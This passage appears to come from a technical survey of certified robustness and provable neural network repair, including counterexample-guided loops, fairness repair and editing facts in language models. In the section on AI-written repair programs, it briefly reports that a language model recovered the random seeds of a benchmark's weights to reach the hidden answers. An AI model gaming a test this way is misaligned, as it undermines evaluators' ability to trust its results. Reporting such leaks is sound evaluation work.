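The random starting point of training may also affect how many examples can be certified. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in that starting point. All were about 99.5% accurate, but the share of images certified at a radius of 0.007 averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. When Le and Cao split their 100 test images into halves, the networks with a higher certified share on one half also tended to have a higher share on the other, with a correlation above 0.96. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31, so choosing the network with the highest certified share would have helped little on new images.

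Le and Cao conclude that many published gains in certified accuracy are smaller than this random variation, but their networks had only ordinary training. When Mao and colleagues repeated their certified training runs from three starting points, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was never above 0.7 percentage points. Small gains are still doubtful, but the variation in these runs was far less than 29 points.

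Whether a photograph receives a certificate seems to depend a lot on the photograph itself. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. All six networks certified 4,311 of the 10,000 test photographs, and none of them certified 2,350. If the networks had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been 507 and 35. The average of about 60% therefore combines some kinds of photograph that nearly always receive a certificate with others that almost never do.

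### Why robustness can need more data

A simplified calculation shows how a learner can have enough examples to be accurate but too few to be robust. Suppose each input has 10,000 measurements. Each measurement has a mean of either +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 5. The learner flips the signs of examples from the second class, averages all its examples, and uses the result as weights. It then classifies an input by the sign of the weighted sum of its measurements.

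One training example is enough to classify more than 99.99% of new inputs correctly. The weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels out over 10,000 measurements, and the weighted sum typically points toward the correct class by about 10,000.

If each measurement can shift by up to 0.5, the worst shift moves every measurement against the sign of its weight. The effects then add up instead of cancelling, and the sum falls by half the total size of the weights. Weights learned from one example have an average size of about 4.1, so the worst shift lowers the sum by about 20,000 and changes nearly every answer. With 25 examples, the average size is about 1.2, so the worst shift lowers the sum by about 5,800 and nearly every answer stays the same.

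If the noise grows with the fourth root of the number of measurements, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number of examples this learner needs for robustness grows with the square root of the number of measurements. The calculation covers one simple learner and very tidy data, so we can't infer from it how many photographs a real network needs.

Experiments with extra data support the same conclusion. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added between 1 million and 10 million artificially generated images to the training data. Certified accuracy tended to rise most for networks that had shown the largest gap between training and test accuracy. The tests used SortNet and similar architectures, so it is unclear how much the ReLU networks in the table would gain.

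### Classes that lie too close together

More data can't raise certified accuracy to 100% if the boxes around inputs from different classes overlap. Suppose inputs from class A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs from class B between 1 and 2. A classifier with its threshold at 1 is always right. But with a radius of 0.1, every input between 0.9 and 1.1 has a box that crosses the threshold. These are a tenth of all inputs, so certified accuracy can't exceed 90%. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the strip of inputs without certificates moves with it.

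When classes overlap, even the best classifier makes some errors, at a rate called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives a ceiling on certified accuracy by blurring the data distribution over the size of the box and calculating the Bayes error of the result. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) attributes the extra error to the requirement that each input get the same answer as its neighbours.

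This ceiling applies to every classifier, however it was trained. It probably doesn't explain why ReLU networks reach only 36% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, since SortNet reaches 40% on the same images at that radius.

### Fog, blur and brightness

A certificate at 8/255 around a clear photograph doesn't cover the same scene in fog, because fog usually changes many pixels by far more than that. Even raising the brightness by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel by 25.5/255. A verifier can still try to certify the network around the foggy photograph separately.

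Certified training also changes how accurately networks classify corrupted images, though without any guarantee. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption that were not used in training. Compared with ordinary training, certified training improved accuracy on blurred, noisy and coarsely pixelated images, but made the networks less resilient to changes in brightness and contrast. The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the most accurate on corrupted images.

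A guarantee covers fog or blur only if the specification describes it, as it did when Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network along the lines between clear and foggy digits. Two other papers used methods based on adding random changes to the input. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies individual images against a range of transformations such as blur. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds how far average accuracy can fall when colours or brightness change across a whole collection of images. The bound depends on how much the images change on average, so a user has to know how different the new conditions will be. The 2026 results above all concern boxes with the same limit for every pixel, so they don't replace either guarantee.

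## Alternating repair and verification

A safety property usually covers one large region, such as every encounter with a distant, slow intruder, and not a separate small box around each training example. Counterexample-guided repair pursues such a requirement with the methods for finite lists. A verifier looks for an input in the region on which the network fails, a repair method corrects that input, and the verifier looks again:

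```
list = empty
network = the trained network
repeat:
    run the verifier on the whole region
    if it proves the requirement: return the network and the certificate
    if it cannot decide, or time runs out: give up
    add the counterexample to the list
    network = smallest repair that is correct on the whole list
    if no such repair exists: give up
```

### Three rounds on the two-unit network

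The earlier bias repair of the network y = h₁ − 2h₂ can serve as the first round. It enforced y ≤ 0.6 at x = 1 and kept y at 0.4 or above at x = 0.5. Suppose y ≤ 0.6 must now hold for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, and the verifier always returns the worst violation.

| Round | Counterexample x | Output there | d₂ after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.2625 |

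The other two bias changes, d₁ and d₃, stay at −0.05, because the kept example prevents the repair from lowering the whole graph further. Raising d₂ moves the peak to the left and lowers it. But each repair brings the output down to 0.6 only at the old peak, so the new peak still exceeds 0.6, by half as much as the old one did. After round 3, the peak is 0.6375, at x = 0.7375. Setting d₂ to 0.3 would satisfy the requirement everywhere, but in exact arithmetic the loop only brings d₂ closer to 0.3 each round and never reaches it.

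A small margin solves the problem. If the repair step uses the bound y ≤ 0.59 while the verifier checks y ≤ 0.6, the fifth repair sets d₂ to about 0.3003, and the verifier can then prove the requirement.

If the loop stops successfully, the requirement provably holds at every input in the region. If each repair was the smallest possible for its list of inputs, the final repair is also the smallest for the whole region, because any smaller change would fail on at least one listed input.

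An unfinished run proves the requirement only at the listed inputs, but it can also show how large a change a full repair needs. After round 3, for example, any bias repair for the whole interval must change some bias by at least 0.2625. If an exact solver finds that no permitted change corrects all the listed inputs, then none can correct the whole region either.

### When the loop must end

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, treat the loop as a method for robust optimisation, which means minimising a quantity under infinitely many constraints. Here there is one constraint for each input:

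minimise J(θ) subject to s(N(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region

J is the objective to minimize over the parameters θ, such as the training loss or the size of the change. The function s is zero or positive exactly when the output is permitted. Each repair step solves the same problem with only the listed inputs.

The loop provably ends for linear models if the region is a polytope, the condition on the output is linear and the verifier returns the worst violation. That violation is then always at a corner of the polytope. Once a corner is on the list of points to repair, every later repair is correct there, so the verifier can return each corner only once. The loop ends because a polytope has finitely many corners.

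The proof also works for a single ReLU or sigmoid unit on a box. Increasing one input moves such a unit's output in only one direction, so we can go from any worst violation to a corner without making the violation smaller. The loop could still take very long because a box can have many corners.

In a network with several units, the worst violation can lie anywhere in the region and move after each repair, as the peak did above. Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop always ends when the region is bounded and repair may change all the parameters. The two-unit example doesn't settle the question, because its weights were fixed.

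For unbounded regions, they found a case in which the loop can run forever. The requirement, with a single parameter θ, is

max(θ − x, 0) + max(−θ, 0) ≥ 1 for every real x

and the cost is max(−θ, 0). The best solution is θ = −1. But the loop can start at θ = 0, which costs nothing, and find the counterexample x = 0. Raising θ to 1 corrects it at no cost, but x = 1 is then a counterexample, so θ rises to 2, and so on. Every repair takes θ further from the solution.

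Even for a linear model, the choice of counterexample can determine whether the loop ends. Suppose the output θ − x must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1, and each repair keeps |θ| as small as possible. Starting from θ = 0, the worst violation is at x = 1, so one repair sets θ to 1 and the loop ends. A verifier that returns any violation might instead return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and continue towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ only as far as the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2 and the loop never ends.

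### Stopping at the first violation

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample, because one is enough to disprove a claim. To test whether this harms repair in practice, Boetius and colleagues modified the verifier ERAN so it could also search for the worst violation. They repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate φ₂, which requires that "clear of conflict" not have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. They also repaired an MNIST network for 50 groups of 25 images, with a box of radius 0.03 around each image. Each repair had a three-hour limit.

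Boetius and colleagues found that using the worst violation took fewer rounds in 79% of the ACAS Xu repairs and 56% of the MNIST repairs. But finding the worst violation took so long that the loop with the early-stopping verifier finished first in 97% of cases on ACAS Xu and 86% on MNIST. The early-stopping loop also completed every repair, while the worst-violation loop ran out of time on 17.5% of the ACAS Xu repairs and 4% of the MNIST repairs. The repaired networks were about equally accurate. None of the failed runs went through an unusually large number of rounds, so the endless repair sequences that are possible in theory don't seem to be a common problem.

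Falsifiers can save more time. They search for counterexamples quickly but can't prove that none exist, so a verifier still has to do that. On MNIST, starting with a falsifier that follows the network's gradients was fastest in 70% of cases, and using the early-stopping verifier alone was fastest in 26%. On ACAS Xu, the same falsifier generally found no counterexamples.

### Success rates and accuracy

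These experiments used the repair step from Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*. It continues ordinary training with a penalty for each counterexample xᵢ:

training loss + Σᵢ μᵢ max(0, −s(N(xᵢ)))

Each weight μᵢ starts at a fixed value and doubles whenever a round of training fails to correct its counterexample. The original training loss helps preserve the network's other answers. As with ProRepair, a failed run doesn't prove that no repair exists. In their 2023 experiments, Boetius and colleagues also required a margin of 0.0001 at the counterexamples.

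In 2021, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared repair methods on 36 ACAS Xu problems, most of which involved property φ₂ on different networks. SpecRepair solved 28. An older loop called nRepair, which sends faulty inputs to a modified copy of the network, solved 29. The method of Goldberger and colleagues, which uses a verifier to find the new weights, ran out of time on every problem. Because the training data are not public, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the original network on sampled inputs. The median was 99.5% for SpecRepair and 87.6% for nRepair.

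One result was much worse than the median. After SpecRepair, the network N₂,₇ satisfied φ₂ but agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Presumably several advisories had nearly equal scores on most inputs, so small changes could alter the choice. When Boetius and colleagues repaired this network without a falsifier, agreement was 99.5%, a difference that a certificate for φ₂ would not show.

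SpecRepair completed all 100 single-image repairs on an MNIST network with 97.8% accuracy, and median accuracy fell to 96.0%. It also completed all ten ten-image repairs, but accuracy fell to 93.1%. nRepair completed 84 of the single-image repairs and none of the ten-image repairs.

### Getting more from each round

A counterexample shows one place where the network is wrong, but there may be many others. In *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*, Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023) therefore collect several counterexamples from different parts of the region and add training points around them. Before running the verifier again, they test the network on old counterexamples and train it more if it still fails.

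Wei and colleagues trained networks for five computing tasks, such as finding a record in a database. The plain loop took between 47 and 175 seconds on four of them and exceeded its 600-second limit on the fifth. Ouroboros took at most 47 seconds on each of those four and 474 on the fifth. For a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return, two rounds of training and verification were enough. In the four tasks for which they compared accuracy with ordinary training, accuracy changed by between a loss of 0.9 percentage points and a gain of 1.6.

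Some models don't need the loop. Only the corners matter for a linear model, so Boetius and colleagues put them all into one optimisation problem and solved it directly. They tested this on small linear models that predict a record's position in a database. With the stricter of two error limits, the direct method produced a correct model in 72% of cases, compared with 58% for SpecRepair, which they limited to two rounds. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so the remaining 28% could not be repaired.

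### Splitting the region and training on bounds

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, train on bounds for the whole region instead of on counterexamples. Like certified training, their method uses gradient descent to improve the worst output that the bounds allow. But it also splits the region during training, and it stops only when the bounds prove the requirement on every piece:

1. Compute output bounds for each piece of the region.
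2. Measure how far the worst output within those bounds is from a permitted one. This is the piece's correctness loss.
3. If the loss is zero on every piece and the network is accurate enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, adjust the weights to reduce both the correctness loss and the ordinary training loss.
5. Cut the pieces with the largest correctness losses in half and start again.

Their small example is a network that scores two actions, "report" and "ignore", for an object near a car. The inputs are the object's speed v towards the car, from 0 to 5, and its direction a, from 0.5 to 2.5:

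q₁ = max(v + 0.5a, 0)

q₂ = max(v − a, 0)

report = q₁ − q₂

ignore = 0.5q₁ + q₂

The score for "report" must always be higher than the score for "ignore". Interval bounds on the whole region allow "ignore" to lead by as much as 11.875, although its largest true lead is 6.375. Halving both input ranges splits the region into four pieces and lowers the largest lead the bounds allow to 9.125. Training is therefore less affected by violations that the bounds allow but no input produces. After 11 iterations, when there were 76 pieces, the correctness loss was zero.

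Lin and colleagues then trained the 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate at least one of their properties. All 36 became provably correct, after an average of about 70 seconds each, and agreed with the original networks on 96.1% of test inputs. Without splitting, 94.4% of the networks became correct and agreement was 94.5%. Nine networks that already met their properties also had about 96% agreement after the same training, so most of the lost agreement probably came from retraining on sampled data rather than from the safety requirements.

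Success isn't guaranteed, since the correctness loss may never reach zero, as *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) points out. In a second test, on predicting vehicle collisions, ART proved 481 of 500 properties. The original network satisfied 328 but was more accurate, at 99.9% compared with 96.8% for ART.

The evidence on which approach works better is mixed. Lin and colleagues trained eight ACAS Xu networks on counterexamples, but this failed to enforce the properties in most cases. They stopped after 20 passes through the data because they saw no further improvement. SpecRepair's later results on φ₂ suggest that part of the problem was how Lin and colleagues' loop used the counterexamples. But when Wei and colleagues trained a database index on counterexamples, they had a verified network in four hours, while training with a penalty based on bounds had not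 finished after 24. They attribute the advantage partly to the small number of inputs, which makes useful counterexamples easier to find.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on whole sets to solve a related problem, finding a function that proves a dynamical system never enters an unsafe state. The method needs no separate verification step, and the paper reports that it is faster than alternating training and verification.

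### How the loop fails in practice

Running out of time is a common failure and can happen during either repair or verification. On a CIFAR-10 network, SpecRepair completed 88 of 100 repairs. Six ran out of time, five failed and one ended without a decision from the verifier.

Repairs can also undo each other. An exact solver prevents this by requiring each repair to correct every counterexample found so far, although such a repair may not exist. Gradient descent may correct one counterexample and bring back another. When Boetius and colleagues repaired a small network that predicts particle collisions, about a tenth of the repairs failed, some because training could not remove all the counterexamples.

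Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, address such conflicts in controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so their tool, ReachECO, keeps the earlier constraints and searches for actions that satisfy them all. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends, though it may end without a safe controller, and note that repair by fine-tuning is generally not guaranteed to end.

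The region may also be too large for the verifier. SpecRepair got no decision on φ₇, which covers the network's entire input space, and ran out of time on φ₈ and on a combination of five properties for N₂,₉. If the verifier can't decide, the loop has no new counterexample to add to its list. More rounds of repair on the same list won't help, but splitting the region or using a stronger verifier may.

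## Testing a repaired network on other examples

Nobody can write a complete specification for photographs, so most of the evidence of how repaired image classifiers treat inputs outside the repair set comes from testing them on such inputs. These tests measure generalisation on inputs similar to the repair set and drawdown on unrelated ones.

### Choosing the two test sets

The unrelated set is usually the standard test collection for the network's original task. For the similar set, researchers either use new images with the same fault or vary the amount of the fault in the images used for the repair. New images are a harder test, because a network can do well on slightly altered versions of the repair images without having learned anything that applies to others.

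Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their foggy-digit repair on new images. Their similar set was 10,000 foggy digits, and their unrelated set was the same 10,000 digits without the fog. Because both sets contain the same handwriting, any difference between the two results must come from the fog.

Even a test on new images can be unreliable if its results were used to choose the settings. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025), You, Mo and colleagues point out that some earlier work used part of the test collection for the repair, or picked the best repaired network by its test results. For most of their datasets, they gave half of the official test collection to the repair methods and kept the other half for the final test. They chose between repaired networks using a third, separate set.

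### Hard photographs

No other set of photographs resembled the 752 difficult ones, so Sotoudeh and Thakur could measure only drawdown. They measured it on about 500 ordinary photographs of the same nine classes, comparing PRDNN with two settings of fine-tuning. All three corrected every listed image.

| Photographs repaired | PRDNN drawdown (points) | Fine-tuning drawdown (points) |
|---|---|---|
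| 100 | 3.6 | 8.2 and 10.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 13.4 and 15.4 |

Repairing all 752 photographs with PRDNN lowered ordinary accuracy from 93.6% to about 88%, while fine-tuning lowered it to about 80% or less. PRDNN's figures are slightly too favorable, because they come from whichever layer lost the least accuracy on these same test photographs. But the gap between the methods is about 40 of the 500 test photographs, which seems too large to be explained by the choice of layer.

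Low drawdown means little unless the repair also worked. A gentler kind of fine-tuning caused no drawdown, but it also corrected very little. It changed one layer, penalised large changes and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set. Afterwards, the network classified at most 28% of the repair set correctly, compared with about 18% of the difficult photographs before.

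### Foggy digits

The results on fog are less favourable to provable repair. The original network classified 96.5% of clear digits correctly but only 19.5% of foggy ones. PRDNN repaired it on lines from clear digits to their foggy versions, and fine-tuning used the same number of points, sampled at random from those lines.

| Method | Gain on fog, 10 lines | Drawdown, 10 lines | Gain on fog, 100 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines |
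|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, last layer | 32.1 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 5.9 |
| PRDNN, layer before it | 30.7 | 1.3 | 42.9 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 4.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 60.0 | 3.2 |

With 100 lines, repairing the last layer raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits to 65.5%. Fine-tuning at the lower learning rate raised it to 79.5% with less drawdown, and took only 1.6 seconds. Repairing the second-to-last layer caused less drawdown than either, but raised accuracy on the foggy digits by 17 points less than fine-tuning did.

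So a proof on the repair set doesn't imply better results elsewhere, though PRDNN seems more dependable than fine-tuning. It gained more when there were only 10 lines, and its results varied little, whereas fine-tuning at the higher learning rate ruined the network's accuracy on clear digits. With 50 lines, fine-tuning at that rate never finished and left this accuracy at about 11%, close to guessing.

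Fine-tuning does not prove that the network is correct along the lines, but the user could check this afterwards. Cutting the lines at the fine-tuned network's borders and checking the corners would show whether the network is correct at every point on them. If it is, the user would have both the guarantee and the larger gain.

### Repairs that keep the architecture

Tao and colleagues repaired three digit classifiers on 100 foggy images each and tested them on 9,000 other foggy images. Repairs made with APRNN generalised better than those made with PRDNN.

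| Hidden layers in the network | APRNN gain | APRNN drawdown | PRDNN gain | PRDNN drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 100 units | 31.5 | 1.3 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 layers of 100 units | 19.1 | 2.7 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 8 layers of 200 units | 24.7 | 1.4 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

The rows for the first and third networks are hard to interpret because the tools edited different layers. In the second network, the tools started from the same layer, and APRNN still gained twice as much with less than a third of the drawdown.

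Tao and colleagues repaired the large photograph classifiers ResNet152 and VGG19 on 50 photographs at the middle of five fog levels, then tested them on the same photographs at the other four levels. Accuracy rose by 19 points on ResNet152 and by 23 on VGG19. The drawdown, or loss of ordinary accuracy, was 1.3 points on ResNet152 and close to zero on VGG19. These drawdown figures are reliable because they were measured on 50,000 photographs. The gains amount to 38 and 46 more correct answers out of 200, all on scenes used in the repair, so they don't measure how the repaired networks handle new scenes in fog.

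APRNN did much worse on networks with curved activation functions. Tao and colleagues tested it with Hardswish and with GELU, which is similar to ReLU but smooth and is used in many language models.

| Foggy images repaired | GELU gain | GELU drawdown | Hardswish gain | Hardswish drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 32.6 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
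| 100 | 13.8 | 42.2 | 25.4 | 25.3 |

All these networks are correct on every listed image. But with 100 listed images, the GELU network lost three points of accuracy on clear digits for every point it gained on foggy ones. This is probably because pushing every unit's sum out of the curved part of the function takes much larger changes than keeping a ReLU's input on one side of zero. Tao and colleagues leave the problem open.

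### Correct on the list and unchanged elsewhere

The rotated-8 experiment shows most clearly what a guarantee on the repair set can leave out. After repairing the five misread foggy 8s at seven angles, Tao and colleagues tested the network on two similar sets:

- other misread foggy 8s, turned to the same seven angles
- the same five 8s, turned in steps of one degree

The original network classified about 36% of each set correctly. APRNN's repair raised accuracy by 61 percentage points on the first set and 64 on the second. The lookup table for polytopes did not improve accuracy on either set.

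REASSURE couldn't finish even an approximate version of this problem in a day. Tao and colleagues then tried it on an easier problem, repairing 500 single points from the same polytopes. The repair succeeded, but again accuracy didn't improve on either test set. Repairing the same 500 points with APRNN improved accuracy on the two sets by 49 and 52 percentage points.

All these methods make the network correct on the inputs chosen for repair. REASSURE and the lookup table neither generalise nor do harm, because a different foggy 8 normally lies in a different linear region, where the repaired network computes exactly what it did before. APRNN changes weights that are used for every input, so repairing one 8 can help with another but can also damage the result on an unrelated 3.

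Accuracy on clear digits rose by 0.07 points, so the damage did not appear in this case. But both similar sets contain only 8s, so a network that labeled too many foggy digits "8" would still score well on them. Testing on clear digits wouldn't reveal the problem either. Foggy images of the other nine digits would have been a useful third test.

### Fairness repair

Some faults concern how a network treats two similar inputs rather than whether either answer is correct. A network that predicts whether someone will repay a loan is individually unfair if changing only that person's gender changes the answer. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called ProF that removes such differences around chosen people. For each person x in the repair set, the network may give either answer, but it must give the same one throughout S(x), the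 set of all inputs that differ from x only in protected attributes such as gender.

ProF first uses gradient descent to make the early layers produce similar features throughout each S(x), then repairs the last layer exactly. In the last-layer repair, a binary variable determines which answer each S(x) gets. The remaining constraints are linear, so the repair is a mixed-integer linear program.

The quality of the bounds matters here too. In a small example from the paper, the protected attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8, and x₂ may vary between −1 and 1:

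h₁ = max(x₁ + 6x₂, 0)

h₂ = max(x₁ − 6x₂, 0)

y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

The answer is positive when y ≥ 0. The network is unfair here because y is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1). Separate intervals for h₁ and h₂ allow each to reach 14, which would make y as low as −1.8. But they can't both be 14, because raising x₂ increases one and lowers the other. ProF keeps the bounds as formulas in x₁ and x₂, so x₂ cancels when it adds them, and the lower bound on y rises to −0.96. Shrinking the two output weights equally can make every answer positive. The separate intervals would require shrinking them from 0.1 to about 0.036, while the formulas allow 0.051, though any value up to 0.0625 would work.

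Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, such as age in a dataset on reoffending or race in one on income. Each repair set had 100 people. After repair, all 100 were provably treated consistently in every case. The two headline figures, 95.93% and 93.16%, measure something else:

- On the full datasets, the share of people whose answer depended on the protected attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43% on average, a relative drop of 95.93%.
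- On 100,000 inputs drawn at random from the input space, it fell from 4.79% to 0.33%, a relative drop of 93.16%.

Both are test results. The proof covers only the sets around the 100 listed people. The paper describes the second result as generalisation "on the entire input space", but a random sample can't prove that the repair generalises that far.

Averaging also raises the first figure. Before repair, the age problem in the reoffending data affected 44.86% of people, far more than most of the other problems, and ProF reduced it to 0.49%. For race in the income data, the share fell only from 4.15% to 1.48%, a drop of 64%. If each of the nine cases counted equally, the average drop would be 89%.

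Ma and colleagues ran four programs that search for unfairly treated inputs, and these found more faults than random sampling did. On average, the programs found 5% to 16% as many such inputs in the networks ProF repaired as in the originals, but for race in the income data, one program found 74% as many.

A network could satisfy the fairness requirement by giving everyone the same answer, so accuracy must also be measured. Repair lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average. Fine-tuning instead on copies of the data with a changed value for the protected attribute lowered it by 1.8 points, but removed only 61% of the unfairness on the full datasets.

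### Comparing many methods under the same conditions

You et al. tested 16 repair methods on five image classifiers, from a small digit network to one with 249 layers and 1,000 classes. Most of the methods offer no proof of correctness. The study included REASSURE and 3M-DNN but not PRDNN or APRNN. It measured generalisation, as the share of faults each method fixed on unseen test images, and not success on the repair set.

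Methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network fixed 14.8% of these faults on average. Methods that adjust selected units fixed 7.3%, and those that work on particular layers, such as REASSURE and 3M-DNN, fixed 6.0%. Repairs fixed more than 5% of the faults without lowering accuracy in only 11 of 63 usable combinations of method and network, and ten of those 11 involved whole-network methods.

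Results were worse on larger networks. A method called Apricot, which moves a network's weights towards those of networks trained on parts of the data, fixed over 70% of the faults in the digit network. On a larger network it fixed 2.6%, and on the largest it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

The study also shows that drawdown can hide new errors, because it is the share of unrelated inputs that the repair breaks minus the share it happens to fix. On one dataset of small photographs, a retraining method called Editable Training left accuracy almost unchanged at about 65.5%, even though it introduced errors on 12.5% of the test images, because it corrected roughly as many others. Someone who had learned where the old network was reliable would find that the new one fails in some of those places.

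Layer-based methods caused the fewest new errors, on 0.9% of test images on average, compared with 1.9% for whole-network methods. But on a face classifier, the layer-based method 3M-DNN caused a 44% increase in a measure of the difference in treatment between racial groups, although from a low starting point.

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for more specialised faults. Its tool estimates how much each unit contributes to a fault, then searches for better weights for the units that contribute most, without using gradients or proofs. On a score that combines the repair with the accuracy kept, it beat the best earlier methods by up to 10.6% at removing backdoors (planted triggers that force a chosen answer) and by up to 11.8% at reducing unfairness, so these margins don't translate directly into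 a number of corrected inputs. The loss of accuracy was usually less than 2%.

### Trying to break nothing

Companies often want an update that keeps every previously correct answer correct. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to do this at Fujitsu for a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes. They chose weights that strongly affected the misclassified images but not the correctly classified ones, then searched for better values. The search rewarded values that corrected errors and penalised values that introduced new ones.

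Nakagawa and colleagues tried 66 combinations of settings, ten times each. For images showing the front or back of a car, some settings improved the network without causing new errors on any test image in the target group. For partly hidden cars, overall accuracy held up, but the repaired network got some images wrong that it had previously got right. They suggest that this is because cars can be hidden in so many different ways.

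When required to break no correct answers on either the training or the test images, the method typically corrected one image or none, and some runs left the weights almost unchanged.

One result was unexpected: checking 1,000 correct images during the search led to more broken answers than checking 500. The score included the term

α × (number still correct) ÷ (number checked)

With α = 6, the penalty for breaking the answer on one image was 0.012 when the search checked 500 images but only 0.006 when it checked 1,000, so a larger keep set lowered the penalty for each broken answer. A hard constraint, as in the linear programs, avoids this problem because it forbids every broken answer in the keep set, however large the set is.

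The Fujitsu team searched for the settings that broke the fewest answers on the test images themselves, so the repair might well have broken some answers on new photographs.

### Repair programs written by AI

Language models can now write the repair program. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small damaged networks and asked it to restore them. The model could write and run analysis programs and run a network at most 50 times, but it could not train anything. They then used a hidden test to check whether the repair had worked.

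Astra passed all 59 repair problems in which the weights alone determined the right answer, but only 25 of the 79 in which the grade depended on photographs it had not seen. Across the whole benchmark of 1,461 problems, it passed all 448 in which the weights determined the answer and 514 of the 742 in which the grade depended on unseen data.

In the most difficult repair tasks, Astra had to undo the effect of further training a pet-breed classifier on mislabelled photographs. In one group of 43 such problems, it chose the size of every correction by judgement, never ran the repaired network, and failed 31. Astra was also poor at judging repairs made by others. When asked which of ten proposed repairs would bring a damaged classifier's accuracy back above a threshold, it passed only 2 of the 27 problems in which the proposals were within 3 to 6 points of the threshold.

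Newer models do much better. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani took 30 problems from ten varied tasks on which Astra had done especially badly. Astra passed 13 and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 29. Choosing problems this way exaggerates the difference, but Astra 6.2 was also the only one of eight models to solve the mislabelled-breed repairs. A pass is still a test result on held-out photographs rather than a proof.

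The benchmark also shows how easily a hidden test can leak. In early versions of some tasks, Astra worked out the random numbers that had generated the initial weights and used them to recover the answers. After the files were rebuilt, its passes on one such task fell from four out of five to none.

### Edits to language models

Developers also edit facts in language models, for instance to replace an outdated answer without retraining. Suppose an edit changes the head of a company from Ada to Ben. Four tests can then give quite different results:

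| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| The edited prompt | "The head of the company is …" |
| Rewording | "Who runs the company?" |
| Implication | "Where did the head of the company go to school?" |
| Realistic use | The model writes a complete answer to a user's question, with no help |

The first two tests are the easiest to pass. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced a widely used editing method, ROME. On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one on every edited prompt and on 96% of rewordings. However, this score only compares those two answers, so "Ben" can be more likely than "Ada" while the model still writes something else.

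Getting an edit to carry over to the implications of the edited fact is much harder. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether related facts changed along with the edited one, and found that editing methods often failed to update them consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested edits under realistic conditions, on questions that the models had originally answered wrongly. The methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with over 95% in earlier evaluations. Much of the difference arose because the earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding words when checking each word of its answer, so an early mistake couldn't affect the rest. In real use, the model continues from its own words. The methods also broke down after only 1,000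 edits in a row.

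## Covering the full operating envelope

Researchers have repaired the network N₂,₉, the usual ACAS Xu test case, on planes, sampled points and boxes in its input space, and finally on the complete input regions of five safety properties.

### Four repairs of one network

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a network to satisfy property φ₈ on ten planes. The linear program had to enforce the property at more than 150,000 corners, and it had a solution only when they repaired the last layer. On points from other planes, the repair fixed 5,176 of 5,466 violations and caused no new violations among 5,466 points that already satisfied the property.

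Fine-tuning all the layers fixed slightly more violations, 5,250, but broke 650 of the good points. A gentler version changed only one layer. When that layer was either of the last two, it fixed all 5,466 violations and broke less than 1% of the good points, which looks about as good as the provable repair on these two measures. But the gently tuned networks were wrong on 10 to 50 of the sampled repair points, compared with only 3 for the original network.

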